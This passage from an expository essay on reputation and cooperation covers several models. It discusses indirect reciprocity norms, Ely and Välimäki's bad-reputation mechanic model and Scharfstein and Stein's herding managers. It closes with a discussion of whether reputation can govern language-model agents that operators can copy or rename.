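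We can estimate how fast disagreement spreads. If two observers each misread one act in twenty, they see the same thing 90.5 per cent of the time. Under stern judging, they agree about a helper if they agree about both the act and the person who asked, or if they disagree about both. Starting from complete agreement, they will agree about 90.5 per cent of people after one round of judgements, 83 per cent after two and 56 per cent after ten. Eventually they agree half the time, as they would by chance. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, stern judges ended up giving one another random reputations.

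Next, 50 players could copy whoever was doing well. Each could follow one of the leading eight rules, help everyone, or help nobody. The eight rules differ only in how they judge people who deal with someone bad. The next table shows these differences and how often players ended up using each rule.

| Rule | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Share of time in use |
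|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | good | good | bad | 30% |
| Consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89% |
| Simple standing | good | good | good | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
| Staying | good | bad | bad | 24% |
| Judging | bad | bad | bad | 50% |

The four rules that give a bad person a good name for refusing to help another bad person almost disappeared. Under these rules, people who never help can earn a good name by refusing one another, and followers of simple standing thought well of 31 per cent of them. Judging survived half the time, but only because its followers came to think everyone was bad and stopped helping, which made them no different from people who never help.

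Consistent standing did best, though the average rate of cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent. That is still far better than if nobody helped, but much of the benefit of tracking reputations depends on people agreeing about them.

Talking can make people's opinions agree, and Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules that fail when opinions are private might work if people discussed what they had seen. But people can also use talk to improve their own standing. In *Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021) simulated agents that exchange claims about one another's honesty. Agents that lie say something close to what the listener already believes, which makes the lie harder to detect. Manipulative agents gained reputation at the expense of others. Gossip may therefore produce agreement without making the shared opinion more accurate.

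People can also reduce disagreement by being slower to condemn. In 2024 Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues showed that private opinions can sustain cooperation if people combine several observations and tolerate some bad acts, a method they summed up as "look twice, forgive once". If Ruth misreads one act in twenty and condemns people after one apparent refusal, she will misjudge a reliable helper 5 per cent of the time. If she watches two acts and condemns only when both look bad, that falls to 0.25 per cent. She would then fail to condemn someone who always refuses about 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes a related remedy, giving people graded scores, so that one misread act lowers a good neighbour's score without necessarily marking him as bad.

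A harder problem is that people may not share a rule for judging others. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* criticises the standard models for assuming that everyone uses the same norm, although experiments find that norms vary between people. If Ruth judges by simple standing and Ben by stern judging, they can watch Sam help Tom, agree about both men's reputations beforehand and about what Sam did, and still disagree about how helping Tom should affect Sam's reputation.

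### The mechanic who won't replace an engine

In the cases so far, acting on reputations has at worst failed to help, but it can also destroy a business that would have done well without it, as with the mechanic in the introduction. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe how the wish to look good can by itself eliminate all the gains from trade. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, sets out the model and its proof.

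Half the cars that come to a garage need a tune-up and half need a new engine, but only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one is worth -2. A good mechanic wants what is best for his customers, while a bad one replaces every engine. Each motorist comes once. She knows what the mechanic did to earlier cars, but not what they needed, and she can leave without a repair, which is worth 0.

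Suppose motorists think there is a 10 per cent chance that a mechanic is bad. If good mechanics are honest, hiring a good one is worth 1 to a motorist. Hiring a bad one is worth −0.5 on average, because he is right half the time. The motorist therefore expects 0.85 and hires the mechanic. She would hire him as long as the chance that he was bad was below two-thirds.

Each engine a mechanic replaces doubles the odds that he is bad, since bad mechanics replace every engine and honest ones replace half. Four replacements in a row would raise the probability that he is bad from 10 to 64 per cent. A fifth would raise it to 78 per cent and end his business.

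Suppose a good mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, and the fifth car needs one too. If he replaces it, he gets 1 today and never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he gets −2 today but proves he is good, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. Assuming motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he then gets 1 from every later customer. The tune-up therefore earns him 3 less today, but more overall if he values each customer at more than three-quarters of the one before.

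The fifth motorist can work out that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and that a bad one will replace her engine. Either way, the repair is right only half the time and she expects to lose 0.5, so she doesn't hire him. Four engine replacements in a row are therefore enough to end a good mechanic's business, so he will be tempted to do a needless tune-up on the fourth car, and that motorist doesn't hire him either. The same reasoning works back to the first motorist, who refuses to hire a mechanic she is 90 per cent sure is good.

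If nobody kept records, a good mechanic would have no reason to do the wrong repair, so every motorist would hire him and expect a payoff of 0.85. With records, everyone gets a payoff of zero, even though the good mechanic cares about his customers.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without it, there can be equilibria in which a good mechanic sometimes gets work, but Wolitzky shows that the most he can expect on average still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient. In Levine and Fudenberg's theorem, by contrast, patience helped the long-lived player. A tiny chance of commitment was enough in the chain-store game, but it isn't enough here. Even if a few mechanics are committed to the right repair, a good mechanic is just as eager to show that he isn't a bad one. If more than a third were committed, motorists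 would hire regardless.

Advisers can also be tempted to protect their reputations instead of giving honest advice. Wolitzky describes a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser either shares the listener's aims or always favours one option. If the adviser cares much more about being believed next time than about the current decision, even an unbiased one avoids recommendations that would make her look biased, so the first round of advice contains no information.

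### Managers who would rather be wrong together

Wanting to look clever can do harm, as can the mechanic's wish to look honest. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that wanting to look clever can lead managers to copy one another.

Suppose Mia and then Noah each decide whether to invest in a similar project. A good market and a bad one are equally likely. Each manager has an even chance of being able, and neither knows whether they are. Able managers all get the same forecast, which is right 80 per cent of the time, while the rest get one that is no better than a coin toss. Mia follows her forecast, and employers expect Noah to follow his. Once the market turns out to be good or bad, they use Bayes' rule to judge how likely he is to be able:

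| | Noah did the same as Mia | Noah did the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| He was right | 65% | 53% |
| He was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong alone is much worse for Noah than being wrong with Mia. Able managers get the same forecast, so if he and Mia make the same mistake, they may both be able but unlucky.

Suppose Mia's forecast is good and she invests, but Noah's is bad. Their forecasts cancel out, so Noah thinks the market is equally likely to be good or bad. He can expect employers to put his chance of being able at about 56 per cent on average if he invests, but only 33 per cent if he doesn't. He therefore invests despite his own forecast. If a good market brings in 1 million dollars and a bad one loses 1.5 million, his decision loses his firm 250,000 dollars on average.

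Employers will realise that Noah copies Mia whatever his forecast, so their opinion of him will stay at 50 per cent when he invests. He may still be afraid to stop, since they could take a refusal to invest as a sign that his forecast differed from Mia's. Like the consultant who works hard for employers who aren't fooled, he is only preventing his reputation from getting worse. But his copying wastes what he knows, whereas the consultant's effort at least produced something.

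This depends on able managers getting the *same* forecast. If their forecasts were equally accurate but independent, employers would judge Noah only by whether he was right. He would then expect the same reputation from investing as from not investing, and could do what was best for the firm.

### What observers can see

Concern for reputation helps a group when the act that makes an agent look good also benefits others. This is true of the consultant, since employers want more output and would expect it from somebody talented. For Ruth and the mechanic, the right act is also what a worse agent would choose. Ruth should refuse Tom, as a selfish neighbour would, and the mechanic should replace the engine, as a bad mechanic would.

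Whether the two coincide depends partly on what observers can see. The leading eight solve Ruth's problem because her neighbours know who was asking. Similarly, if an independent inspector told motorists what every car had needed, they would hold a new engine against the mechanic only if it was needless, since good and bad mechanics would both replace a bad engine. But when people keep private lists, Ruth can be right to refuse by her own list and still look selfish to someone with a different one.

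Agreement isn't enough to prevent the mechanic's trouble, though, since the motorists all have the same record and draw the same correct conclusion from it. *When is Reputation Bad?* identifies two conditions behind this trouble in a more general class of games. His customers can choose not to deal with him, and any action that would make them want to hire him could also be taken as a sign that he is bad. If the law required every motorist to use his garage, he could not lose their business, so he would have no reason to do needless tune-ups.

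The outcome also depends on whether observers will return. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided if everyone has long-run aims. For example, a taxi firm with a hundred cars might risk sending one to a mechanic it doubts, because what it learned would help with the other ninety-nine. A motorist who comes only once bears the risk, while only later motorists benefit from what she learns.

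But a long relationship doesn't always help. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) models an adviser who may have no expertise and a consumer who keeps coming back. An adviser without expertise can't imitate one who has it, because she doesn't know what the expert would recommend. Her concern for her reputation never benefits the consumer, and if it is strong enough, the market can break down completely.

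### Agents that can be copied or replaced

All these models assume that an agent keeps the same name. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this is untrue of agents built on language models, which people increasingly use for tasks such as booking travel and negotiating contracts. An operator can change such an agent's underlying model, instructions or memory, copy it, or discard it and start again under another name. Hu and colleagues list eight things a reputation system needs, including a lasting identity, consistent behavior, and new identities that are hard to create. They conclude that reputation can't govern these agents, and recommend monitoring and restricting their actions in real time.

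Cheap new names are a serious problem. If Tom could buy a new name for less than the 1 he saves by refusing a favour, and the town trusted newcomers, he could refuse every time and never suffer for it. To prevent this, the town would have to be suspicious of every newcomer.

Hu and colleagues go further and trace all eight requirements to having a body that lasts and can suffer. That seems too strong, since firms have reputations without bodies, even though they replace their staff and methods. The chain in the chain-store game needs only somebody who profits from its name and controls what it does, whether or not it can feel hurt when competitors stop fearing it. The operator of a software agent could have the same incentive, provided that customers know who the operator is and the operator can't easily change its name. But if the operator can replace the agent overnight, a year of good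 service is mainly evidence of how carefully the operator chooses its agents, and weaker evidence of what the current one will do.
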